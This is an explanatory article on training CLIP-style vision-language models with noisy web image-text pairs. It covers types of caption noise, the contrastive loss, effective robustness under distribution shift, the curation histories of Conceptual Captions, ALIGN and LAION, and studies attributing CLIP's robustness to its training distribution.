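# Pre-training on noisy image-text data from the web, and what the noise does to model robustness

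## What are noisy image-text pairs, and how does a model learn from them?

A noisy image-text pair is an image with text that describes it badly or not at all. Most such pairs come from web pages. The text is often alt-text, which a page supplies in place of an image, and people wrote it for shoppers or search engines rather than for machine learning. Developers gather hundreds of millions to billions of these pairs for pre-training, the first and largest training run of a foundation model (a large model that they later adapt to many tasks). The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million pairs. People now use the name for any model trained the same way.

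CLIP models became famous partly for robustness, meaning that they keep more of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images than older classifiers do. Their training data are more varied than the older classifiers' data, covering a wider range of images and subjects, and also noisier, with more text that doesn't fit its image. These two properties are separate. Shuffling all the captions in a varied dataset would leave its variety unchanged but destroy the match between text and images.

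### What the pairs look like

Some web captions are fine. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a wine bottle with the short but accurate caption "vintage wine". Others are useless as descriptions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* points out that many titles in YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million items from the photo site Flickr, are automatically generated file names. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues), the paper behind Google's CLIP-like model ALIGN, lists alt-texts such as "1920x1080" and "alt_img". Simple rules catch most text of this sort, so it is probably the smallest part of the problem.

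Vague captions are harder to detect. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of birds over a lake at sunset whose web caption reads "from bridge near my house". A potted plant on some rocks has a caption about a house door in Reichenfels, Austria, and a picture of a castle has one about when it replaced an earlier castle. These captions may well be true, but they give a model very little information about what is in the picture.

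In other pairs, the text belongs to a different image. Maini and colleagues trace most of these cases to missing image links, where the page's text is unchanged but an unrelated image now loads.

### Kinds of noise, and how common they are

A mismatched pair is strictly one whose text does not describe its image. Maini and colleagues sorted 500 pairs from LAION, a large public web dataset, by hand and found no relation between image and text in 3.7% of them, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way. Conceptual Captions is an older set of 3.3 million pairs, which its makers filtered down from 500 million images. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 3% of its pairs are unrelated, while *BiCro* (2023) gives a range of 3% to 20% that includes weakly matched pairs. These low figures describe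 data that had already been cleaned. LAION's makers had used a CLIP model to drop pairs whose image and text looked too dissimilar, so the raw web surely has a higher share of mismatched pairs.

Uninformative text is harder to count because it is a matter of degree. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that captions in LAION-2B, the two-billion-pair English part of LAION, often contain product names, irrelevant details or poor grammar. Heavy filtering does not solve this problem. DataComp-1B keeps only roughly a tenth of an original 12.8 billion pairs, but *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) still rates its captions as relatively low in quality.

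Another kind of noise is captions that only repeat words printed in the image, as on book covers, posters and advertisements. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion LAION-2B images and found printed text in 54.6% of them. In about a third of all the images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. In Maini and colleagues' hand-sorted sample, printed words were the only link between image and caption in 20.7% of pairs.

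Whether such a pair counts as noisy depends on what the model is for. The caption matches the text printed in the image, so a model can learn to read from it. But Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on subsets rich in these captions, and the models became good at spotting text while losing most of their ability on ordinary image tasks. Maini and colleagues found in a controlled experiment that images that matched their captions only through printed text did as much damage as mislabelled ones. The definition also affects the clean fraction η, which is the share of pairs whose text matches the image, and therefore the noise rate, 1 − η. On the hand-sorted LAION sample, η is 96.3% if a match through printed words counts, and 75.6% if only a match with the visual content does.

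Duplicates are a fault of the collection rather than of any one pair. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster et al., 2023) estimates that roughly 700 million of the dataset's images, about a third, are duplicates. Near-duplicates of test images matter more than other copies, because a model trained on them would score too well on those tests. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing training data, flagged about 2.8% of its downloaded samples as near-duplicates of images in its test sets and removed them.

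Harmful content, such as the pornographic images that Jia and colleagues removed, is a separate problem, since a harmful image can have an accurate caption. An attacker can also plant deliberately mismatched pairs, usually very few, to change a model's behaviour.

Artificial noise is therefore an imperfect substitute for real web noise. Researchers usually create a known noise rate by taking a clean dataset and swapping captions at random. *PC²* (2024) argues that a swapped caption may still fit its new image, because one image can have several reasonable captions. Random swapping also produces only mismatched captions, not vague ones or ones that repeat text printed in the image.

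### The contrastive loss

A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and scales it to length one. The dot product of an image vector *v* and a text vector *t* is then their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Training should make this similarity high for pairs that belong together.

In each training step the model receives a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives an N × N table. The recorded pairs lie on the diagonal. The other N² − N combinations serve as negatives, that is, as examples of what does not match. For each image, the loss divides the similarities by a temperature τ and puts them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive shares adding up to one. The loss for that image is the negative logarithm of the share that falls to its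 recorded text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

A second loss measures how well the model picks out, for each text, which of the N images it came with. It applies the softmax down the columns of the table instead of along the rows. The full loss is the average of the two. *Clipstral* (2026), which describes an encoder that Mistral released in November 2026, still uses this symmetric loss, with a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs and about 150,000 pairs per step.

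The formula includes no check on whether a text accurately describes its image. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the training signal depends only on which text came with which image. A small example shows what happens when an image comes with the wrong text. Suppose the batch containing the photograph of birds over a lake has three captions, one about birds, one about a potted plant and one about a castle. A partly trained model gives them similarities to the photograph of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the temperature is 0.05.

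| Caption | Similarity | Divided by τ | Exponential | Share | Loss if this is the recorded caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.30 | 6 | 403.4 | 0.976 | 0.025 |
| Potted plant | 0.10 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| Castle | 0.05 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 | 5.02 |

If the web page supplied the bird caption, the loss is about 0.025 and there is almost nothing left to learn. If it supplied the plant caption, the loss is about 4.02, and it would be higher still for a better model. The model changes according to the slope of the loss, which is (share − 1)/τ for the recorded caption and share/τ for any other. With the right record, the slope on the bird caption is about −0.5, which pulls it gently towards the image. With the wrong record, the slope is about −19.6 on the plant caption, which pulls it towards the image, and +19.5 on the bird caption, which pushes it away. The bad pair therefore acts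 on the model about forty times as strongly as the good one, and in the wrong direction.

In practice, the bird caption would rarely be in the batch, and the wrong text paired with the image would score about the same as the other unrelated texts. The loss is then near ln N, or about 10.4 for CLIP's batch of 32,768. The pull towards the wrong text is still nearly at full strength, while the push away from the other texts is split among thousands of them.

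The temperature, τ, controls how sharply the softmax separates high similarity scores from low ones. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that lower values strengthen the push from hard negatives, the wrong captions that look nearly right. Lower values also increase the loss from a bad record. In the example, the plant caption gives a loss of 1.15 at τ = 1, against 0.95 for the bird caption. At τ = 0.01, the losses are 20 and nearly zero. Developers usually let the model learn τ during training. Jia and colleagues started it at 1.0 and trained it along with the model's other parameters.

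### Captions that fit but count as wrong

Mismatched pairs are false positives because the loss treats them as matches. The loss also creates false negatives, because it treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for an image, including any that happens to fit. Han and colleagues treat these false negatives as part of the same problem, which they call "noisy correspondence".

If the second caption in the example is also about birds over a lake and also scores 0.30, each of the two fitting captions gets just under half of the softmax probability, and the loss is about 0.70 even though the model has made no mistake. The loss can only go much lower if the model learns to tell the two captions apart. The slope on the unrecorded caption is about +10, half as strong as the push in the mismatched case, so training pushes a correct description away from the image.

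Larger batches make false negatives more common. If one random caption in 10,000 fits a given image, a batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about three such captions for each image, and a batch of 150,000 about fifteen. Duplicates add to the total, since two copies of one photograph with different captions make each caption a false negative for the other copy. Jia and colleagues cut the batch from 16,384 pairs to 2,048 for this reason when they adapted ALIGN to small datasets, one of which had only about 30,000 training images. Li and colleagues instead used soft labels, which give partial credit to other captions in the batch that seem to fit. Cleaning the captions would not help, because both bird captions are accurate and the error is assuming that each image has exactly one accurate caption.

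### Two ways to test what a model has learned

After training, researchers use or test the model on other tasks, called downstream tasks. The most common is image classification, which a CLIP model can do without further training. In zero-shot classification, as this is called, the tester writes each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", runs the phrases through the text encoder, and assigns the image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. The calculation is the same as in the bird example, with class names in place of captions, and the text vectors replace the trained weights of an ordinary classifier. The wording of the phrases affects accuracy somewhat. Jia and colleagues gained 2.9 percentage points on ImageNet, the standard test of recognising 1,000 kinds of objects, by averaging over many phrasings of each class name. Without using any of ImageNet's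 training images, ALIGN reached 76.4% accuracy on the test and CLIP reached 76.2%.

A linear probe tests the image encoder without the text encoder. The tester freezes the image encoder, uses it to compute vectors for a set of labelled images, and trains only a linear classifier on those vectors. On ImageNet this gave 85.5% for ALIGN and 85.4% for CLIP. The nine-point gap between these and the zero-shot scores doesn't measure the harm from noisy captions, because the probe learned from ImageNet's labels and the zero-shot classifier did not. The probe depends only on the quality of the image features, while zero-shot accuracy also depends on how well the model matches images to words. Bad captions could in principle damage that matching and leave the features largely intact, so a finding about noise from one test may not hold for the other.

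### Robustness under distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained or tuned on and the data it is tested on. Tests without such a shift are called in-domain, and tests with one are called out-of-domain. Out-of-domain tests for image classifiers usually keep ImageNet's classes and change the pictures. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) uses seven such test sets.

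| Test set | How it differs from the ordinary ImageNet test |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, from a repeat of ImageNet's own collection procedure |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong |
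| ImageNet-Vid and YTBB anchors (two sets) | Single frames from videos, in 30 and 24 broad classes |

Raw accuracy on these sets is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that is better at ImageNet tends to be better at all of them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and found that for the standard ones, which had trained on ImageNet alone, ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They therefore count only what lies above the prediction, and call it effective robustness:

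$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is a line fitted to the standard models' accuracies. The fit uses the logit of each accuracy *x*, ln *x* − ln(1 − *x*), because the points fall on a straight line on that scale (*Interpreting CLIP*, 2023).

Taori and colleagues compare a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift with another that scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the line predicts that the shift lowers the logit of accuracy by 0.5. The first model's predicted accuracy under shift is then 70.8%, so its effective robustness is +4.2 points. The second model's predicted accuracy is 84.5%, so its effective robustness is −8.5 points, even though it is more accurate on both tests. Real values for ImageNet-style classifiers were small. The best examples that Taori and colleagues list for models with much more training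 data were between 1.1 and 2.1 points, and one network trained with 300 million extra images was slightly below zero.

Effective robustness can rise even as a model's accuracy falls on both standard and shifted data. On one of the video tests, models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to pixels gained 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but their accuracy under shift was 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary versions. Effective robustness can also stay the same while a model gets worse, which happens if bad captions lower its standard and shifted accuracy together, along the line. Evaluating a model therefore requires both its effective robustness and its accuracy under shift.

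On ImageNet-A, the line bends at ResNet-50's accuracy because the dataset's makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. A zero-shot CLIP model has not been tuned on ImageNet, so even the "standard" test is somewhat out of distribution for it, which makes a comparison with ImageNet-trained networks less clean than it looks. *Accuracy on the Line* places two CLIP models well above the line on all seven sets, but even such models can rank differently from one test set to another. ALIGN and CLIP are nearly tied on ImageNet and exactly tied on ImageNetV2, but ALIGN leads by 3.3 points on ImageNet-R and CLIP leads by 1.4 on ImageNet-A.

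Researchers also use "robustness" for other things. One is accuracy on images that testers have corrupted with blur, fog or compression damage. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to such artificial changes often brings little or no robustness to natural shifts. Another is resistance to misleading cues, such as a word printed on an object that names something else. Models that learned from captions copied from text in the image are clearly at risk of this error. Robustness can also mean resistance to planted training data, where a model may fail on an ordinary test image because someone put a handful of image-text pairs on the web before it was trained.

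## Why train on web pairs instead of carefully labelled images?

Before CLIP, researchers mostly trained image models on hand-labelled photographs. ImageNet's usual training set has 1.28 million photographs. COCO and Visual Genome, which crowd workers annotated, offered only about 100,000 training photos each. Such labels are mostly right, but each one costs money. A classifier trained on ImageNet also can't name anything outside its 1,000 classes.

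Some groups had already turned to the web for cheaper labels, such as the hashtags on Instagram photos. But *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* points out that the leading projects of this kind still fixed their classes in advance, at 1,000 in one case and 18,291 in another. Ordinary text isn't limited to a fixed set of classes, and web pages already contain billions of images with text attached. It was unclear how much cleaning that text needed.

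### Conceptual Captions: heavy cleaning, few pairs

In *Conceptual Captions*, Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from billions of web pages to train models that write captions. They needed fluent sentences that a model could learn to produce from the picture alone, so they cleaned the alt-text heavily. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* reports how much each step removed. Filters for image size, shape and adult content removed more than 65% of the candidates. Text filters then kept only 3% of the remaining candidates. Next, an image classifier labelled each picture, and the pipeline removed the pairs in which no word of the text matched a label, around 60% of those left.

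The pipeline then replaced or deleted names, places and dates in the captions, so that "Crowd at a concert in Los Angeles" became "Crowd at a concert" and "Italian cuisine" became "cuisine". It discarded about another 20% of the pairs because these edits left their text too short or inconsistent. Finally, Google kept only concepts mentioned more than 100 times, which left about 16,000 and removed baguettes, bridles and funnels.

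Well under 1% of the candidates survived the cleaning, leaving 3.3 million pairs for training. The captions were good. *Large-scale representation learning from visually grounded untranscribed speech* (2019) reports that at least two of three raters approved 90.3% of a sample of 4,000. But the cleaning reduced variety. Removing names makes sense when training a model to write captions, since it can't infer a singer's name from the image. But a model that only matches images with texts could have used "Italian" to learn what Italian food looks like. *Conceptual 12M* (2021) later relaxed the same pipeline to get 12 million pairs.

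### ALIGN: light cleaning, 1.8 billion pairs

Jia and colleagues followed the Conceptual Captions procedure for collecting alt-text but dropped most of the cleaning. They removed pornographic, small and very elongated images, near-duplicates of test images, and images with more than 1,000 different alt-texts. They also removed alt-texts that were shared by more than ten images, contained very rare words, or had fewer than three words or more than twenty. None of these rules checked whether the text fitted the image. This left 1.8 billion English pairs, more than 500 times as many as in Conceptual Captions. They print six random examples and mark one as clearly noisy, a picture with the text "thumbnail for version as of 21".

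To find out what they had gained, they trained the same model on the 3 million cleaned pairs of Conceptual Captions and on random samples of their own data. They scored each model on three tests. Two are COCO retrieval tests, which measure how often the model ranks the right caption first for an image, or the right image first for a caption. The third takes each ImageNet test image, finds the most similar training image according to the model, and checks whether the two belong to the same class.

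| Training data | Right caption first (%) | Right image first (%) | Right ImageNet class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million cleaned pairs | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| 3 million noisy pairs | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| 6 million noisy pairs | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| 12 million noisy pairs | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |
| 10% of the noisy data (about 180 million) | 52.0 | 39.2 | 68.8 |
| All the noisy data (1.8 billion) | 55.4 | 41.7 | 69.3 |

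At equal size, the cleaned dataset gave much better results, with retrieval scores more than twice as high. Six million noisy pairs nearly matched it on ImageNet, and 12 million beat it on all three tests. Interpolating between those two sizes, the noisy data would match the cleaned set at roughly 7 million pairs on ImageNet and 8 to 9 million on retrieval, so one cleaned pair was as useful as two or three noisy ones. Heavy cleaning had left Google with hundreds of times fewer pairs, so it did more harm than good for a developer able to train on all of them.

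Jia and colleagues drew every noisy sample at random from one collection, so the noise rate was presumably about the same in each. The experiment therefore shows that more data helped at that noise rate, which is a narrower claim than "scale makes up for noise". They had no cleaned set of 12 million pairs to compare, and it might well have scored higher still. They also didn't isolate the effect of mismatched captions, because Conceptual Captions differs from ALIGN's data in wording and range of concepts too. Some of the cleaned set's advantage at 3 million pairs could come from tidy sentences that resemble COCO's.

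Part of the noisy data's later lead comes from the choice of model. The large model in the table overfitted the small cleaned set, learning its examples too specifically. A smaller model did better on the same cleaned pairs, scoring 22.1%, 17.3% and 48.9%. The 12-million sample beats those scores by only 1.7, 0.2 and 2.5 points.

Adding noisy data also helps less as the dataset grows. Increasing it from about 180 million pairs to 1.8 billion added 3.4 and 2.5 points on retrieval but only 0.5 on ImageNet. For the smaller model, the same increase added less than one point on every test. A developer with 1.8 billion pairs may therefore gain more from better pairs than from more pairs, although the trade-off between quality and quantity measured at 3 million pairs can't be assumed to hold at that scale.

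The comparison did not measure robustness, because COCO and the ordinary ImageNet test contain no deliberate distribution shift. Jia and colleagues tested only the finished ALIGN model on shifted images, not the models trained on the cleaned and noisy samples. The ablation therefore gives no evidence that noise improves robustness or leaves it unharmed.

### How OpenAI and LAION chose their pairs

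OpenAI considered YFCC100M, the Flickr collection, as a ready-made source for CLIP. Only about 15 million of its 100 million photos remained after a filter for titles or descriptions in natural English, so OpenAI gathered 400 million new pairs from a variety of public websites. It started from a list of 500,000 search queries, made up of

- every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia,
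- two-word phrases whose words tend to occur together,
- the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume,
- and any remaining entries from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning.

OpenAI selected pairs whose text included one of the queries, up to 20,000 pairs per query. The cap kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones. The 400 million pairs average only 800 per query, so most queries must have fallen far short of the cap. This selection for variety is the main difference from ALIGN, whose data kept the mix of subjects found on the web.

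OpenAI also made the training task easier to learn from noisy text. Its first model was trained to predict each caption word for word, which is hard when the text beside an image could be a description, a comment or something only loosely related. Predicting an unordered set of words instead made learning about three times as fast on ImageNet, and switching to the contrastive task sped it up by another factor of four.

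OpenAI released its CLIP models but not their training data. LAION, a nonprofit research organisation, set out to build a public equivalent from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted every image that had alt-text and dropped the pair if the text had fewer than five characters or the image file was under 5 kilobytes. They then used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compute each remaining pair's CLIP score, the cosine similarity between its image and text embeddings. They kept only pairs that scored at least 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples.

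For the larger LAION-5B dataset, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else. The filter still removed about 90% of some 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in other languages, and 1.27 billion have text whose language the software couldn't identify, often product or place names.

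People often describe all these datasets as raw web data, but every one of them went through some selection.

| Dataset | Pairs | Main selection by text | Check that the text fits the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | Language, tone and wording; names replaced | A word must match an automatic image label |
| CLIP's training set | 400 million | Must contain one of 500,000 queries, with a cap on each | None described |
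| ALIGN's training set | 1.8 billion | Length and word frequency | None |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | At least five characters | CLIP score of at least 0.3 |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | At least five characters | CLIP score of at least 0.28 (English) or 0.26 |

LAION's check also makes the dataset depend on OpenAI's unpublished data, since it used a model trained on those data to select the pairs. Models that Schuhmann and colleagues trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's results, including under distribution shift. But because LAION is filtered, these results are little evidence of how a model would do if trained on all 50 billion images.

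### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Nobody can check billions of images by hand, and LAION's automatic filters missed illegal material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known child sexual abuse material and found many hundreds of matches. LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023.

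In August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links using more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations. It considers this an upper limit on links to material known at the time, because many of the links were probably dead. LAION also removed links to private information about children. A stricter edition excludes most of the pornography, which leaves out about 3% of the original pairs.

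So few illegal images would make no measurable difference to a model's accuracy, but they show that scale brings problems unrelated to how well captions match. Privacy is another such problem. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) estimates that CommonPool, the original collection behind DataComp, includes at least 136,000 images of résumés, and that its face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million real faces. Outsiders could find these problems because the datasets were public, but they can't run the same checks on a company's private collection.

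### What developers use in 2026

Open projects still draw on the same few collections. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) releases new captions for about 490 million images. About 325 million of these images come from DataComp, and most of the rest come from subsets of LAION, Conceptual 12M and similar sets. The paper describes machine-written captions as standard for training image generators, so developers in that field often keep the web's images and discard its text.

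Hong and colleagues note that companies often do not reveal their training data, so company practice is harder to establish. The companies behind Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. The largest private collections contain at least 100 billion pairs, far more than any public dataset.

Public datasets also degrade over time, because most are lists of web addresses and each user has to download the images again. *Context-Aware Group Captioning via Self-Attention and Contrastive Features* (2020) could obtain only 2.8 million of the 3.3 million Conceptual Captions images. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 99.6 million successful downloads from a DataComp pool of 128 million. Two teams that train on the same dataset in different years may therefore use noticeably different data. Addresses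 that now return a different image do more harm than dead ones. LAION's users can detect such changes by comparing each download with a fingerprint that LAION computed in 2023. *MONET* (2026), a set of 103.8 million pairs selected from about 2.9 billion, avoids the problem by including the image files.

Video is a newer source of image-text pairs. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues introduced LAION's Big Video Dataset in *LAION-BVD* (August 2026). They collected 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl, tried to download 130 million of the videos and obtained 80 million, totalling 13.5 million hours. They then took about 300 million frames at scene changes and captioned each one using a small vision-language model, which takes images and produces text. The pairs contain no alt-text, so any errors in them come from the captioning model rather than from web pages.

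They then trained CLIP models of the same size on 300 million samples from each of three sources. The retrieval columns show how often the right answer on COCO is among the model's top five results.

| Source | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Finding the image (%) | Finding the caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION | 51 | 59 | 38 | 44 | 53 | 71 |
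| DataComp | 58 | 64 | 44 | 49 | 52 | 70 |
| Video frames | 28 | 40 | 19 | 23 | 63 | 80 |

The video frames gave the best retrieval and by far the worst classification. Most of the classification gap comes from the captions. A smaller model trained on 128 million samples with DataComp's web text reached 40% accuracy on ImageNet. When Hochlehnert and colleagues replaced that text with captions from their own pipeline, accuracy fell to 23%, close to the 19% for video frames. Web text is evidently more useful for learning to name objects than these short generated captions, perhaps because it includes the specific names that Conceptual Captions also removed. A better captioning model might recover some of the loss.

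Two of their models allow a rough comparison of effective robustness, since both have the same architecture and score 22% on ImageNet. The one trained on video frames scores 30% on ImageNet-R, 14% on ImageNet-Sketch and 19% on ImageNetV2, while the one trained on DataComp scores 28%, 15% and 21%. The differences are small and don't all favour the same model, so this one pair gives no sign that either data source produces more effective robustness.

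## Where does the robustness of models trained on web pairs come from?

CLIP lost far less accuracy under distribution shift than earlier image classifiers when OpenAI tested it in 2021. Models trained on ImageNet typically score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the ordinary ImageNet test, while the CLIP models lost only about 6. Their losses on many other shifted test sets were also smaller. Years of work on training methods had brought no comparable gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

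CLIP differed from the older classifiers in several ways at once, so the result didn't show which difference mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes:

- the size of the training set, 400 million images
- the training distribution, meaning which kinds of images the set contains and in what proportions
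- learning from text instead of class labels
- the contrastive loss
- the prompts, such as "A photo of a dog", that turn class names into a classifier at test time

OpenAI had already found that architecture and model size made no difference to the robustness of its own CLIP models. Fang and colleagues tried to rule out the other possible causes one by one. They tested whether each affected effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift exceeds the level predicted from its accuracy without the shift.

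### Ruling out causes one at a time

For dataset size, they relied mainly on earlier experiments. Taori and colleagues and *Accuracy on the Line* trained models on random subsets of a dataset and found that smaller subsets lowered accuracy on both standard and shifted test sets, along the same line. Adding more images of the same kind therefore makes a model more accurate without changing its effective robustness.

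To test the role of text, Fang and colleagues needed a set of images with both class labels and ordinary captions, but none existed. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, but the standard 2012 release doesn't include their original text. An older release from 2011 lists the web addresses of 14.2 million images. Fang and colleagues selected the Flickr addresses that belonged to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, kept the images that were also in the 2012 training set, and retrieved their titles, descriptions and tags. After removing profanity, they had 463,622 captioned images, a little over a third of the training set, which they named ImageNet-Captions. The text is typical of Flickr, with a photo of a payphone titled "A Phone Call at Night" and one of a rocking chair titled "SILENT ROCKER". But the class name appears somewhere in the text of 94% of the images, so the dataset is probably cleaner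 than most web data.

They then trained a ResNet-50 image encoder on these images in two ways, once from the captions with CLIP's contrastive loss and once from the class labels. The label-trained version was much more accurate, so a fair comparison needs label-trained models that were trained on fewer images and reached about the same ImageNet accuracy as the caption-trained one.

| Training signal | Share of images used | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
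|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 30% | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions | 100% | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Class labels | 40% | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Class labels | 100% | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

By interpolation between the 30% and 40% rows, a label-trained model with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 25.3%, 11.9%, 4.1% and 6.9% on the four shifted sets. The caption-trained model scores slightly lower on three of them and slightly higher on ObjectNet, so it does not show the large robustness gains of OpenAI's CLIP.

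Fang and colleagues tested whether half a million captions were too few for language to help. They took the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs, and trained a new image encoder to match it. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, or to 38.3% if they froze the text encoder, but effective robustness did not improve. They also replaced each caption with a template containing the class name. This raised accuracy to 50.5%, 19 points higher than with the original Flickr text, again with no gain in effective robustness. The Flickr text therefore gave no robustness advantage over the templates.

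Fang and colleagues next kept a varied set of images but removed most of the language. CLIP models show effective robustness when trained on YFCC-15M, a set of roughly 15 million Flickr photos with English text that OpenAI had also used. The researchers trained an image encoder on the same photos without any text, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns to match two altered copies of one image. To turn the encoder into a classifier, they searched the photos' titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept only photos that matched exactly one class. That left 1.7 million photos, 11.4% of the total, in 953 classes with between 1 and 280,351 photos each.

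The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift, while CLIP, with all the captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Their effective robustness was similar, even though the classifier had no language model. The classifier still got its rough labels from the captions. Accuracy fell if training went on too long, in one set-up from 32.1% after one pass through the labelled photos to 27.1% after five. Fang and colleagues note that stopping early is known to help when labels are noisy.

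The remaining candidates were the contrastive loss and the prompts. Three image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no effective robustness, which counts against the loss. Fang and colleagues also tested over a hundred prompt variations on an already trained CLIP model, changing the templates and class names and even surrounding the names with random words. Some variations increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect.

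"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" (Fang et al., 2022) concludes that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Text matters indirectly, because it lets developers use a wide range of images without labeling them consistently.

This argument by elimination is convincing, but it depends on having considered every plausible cause. The one that remains, "training distribution", includes subjects, artistic styles, camera angles, backgrounds, and how often each occurs. Because the experiments had only two main sources of images, ImageNet and Flickr, they couldn't show which of these factors matters.

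### Six sources, and what happens when they are mixed

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared more sources. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each of six:

| Source | Where the pairs come from | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million |
| LAION | Web pages in Common Crawl | 15 million |
| Conceptual 12M | Web pages | 12 million |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 12 million |
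| Shutterstock | A stock-photo site | 15 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million |

Models trained on all six sources followed the same line on ImageNetV2, but they diverged on the other tests. Shutterstock was best on sketches. RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which fits the forums it draws from, where people mostly post photographs of things. LAION, Conceptual 12M and Shutterstock did best on the art and cartoons of ImageNet-R. Wikipedia was more carefully curated, but it did not consistently beat sources with little filtering.

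When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, its robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source, rather than combining the strengths of both. Using all 30 million pairs raised accuracy but left the model on almost the same line. As the proportions shifted from all YFCC to all LAION, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models gave the same in-between line, so developers can predict a mixture's robustness with little extra compute before training on it.

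A simple mathematical model explains why. Suppose there are two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each image is a vector *yθ* plus random noise, where *θ* is the direction that separates the classes in the training data. (The noise here is scatter in the images and has nothing to do with captions.) Each test set has its own direction and its own signal-to-noise ratio ρ². With Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, in place of the logit, the two accuracies of a trained model satisfy

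$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx \frac{\cos(\theta_{\text{shift}},\theta)\,\rho_{\text{shift}}}{\cos(\theta_{\text{standard}},\theta)\,\rho_{\text{standard}}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

The fraction is the slope of the line, and a steeper slope means more robustness. The number of training images and the details of the training method cancel out, leaving only the directions and the difficulty of the two test sets. This agrees with the finding that training set size alone doesn't change effective robustness.

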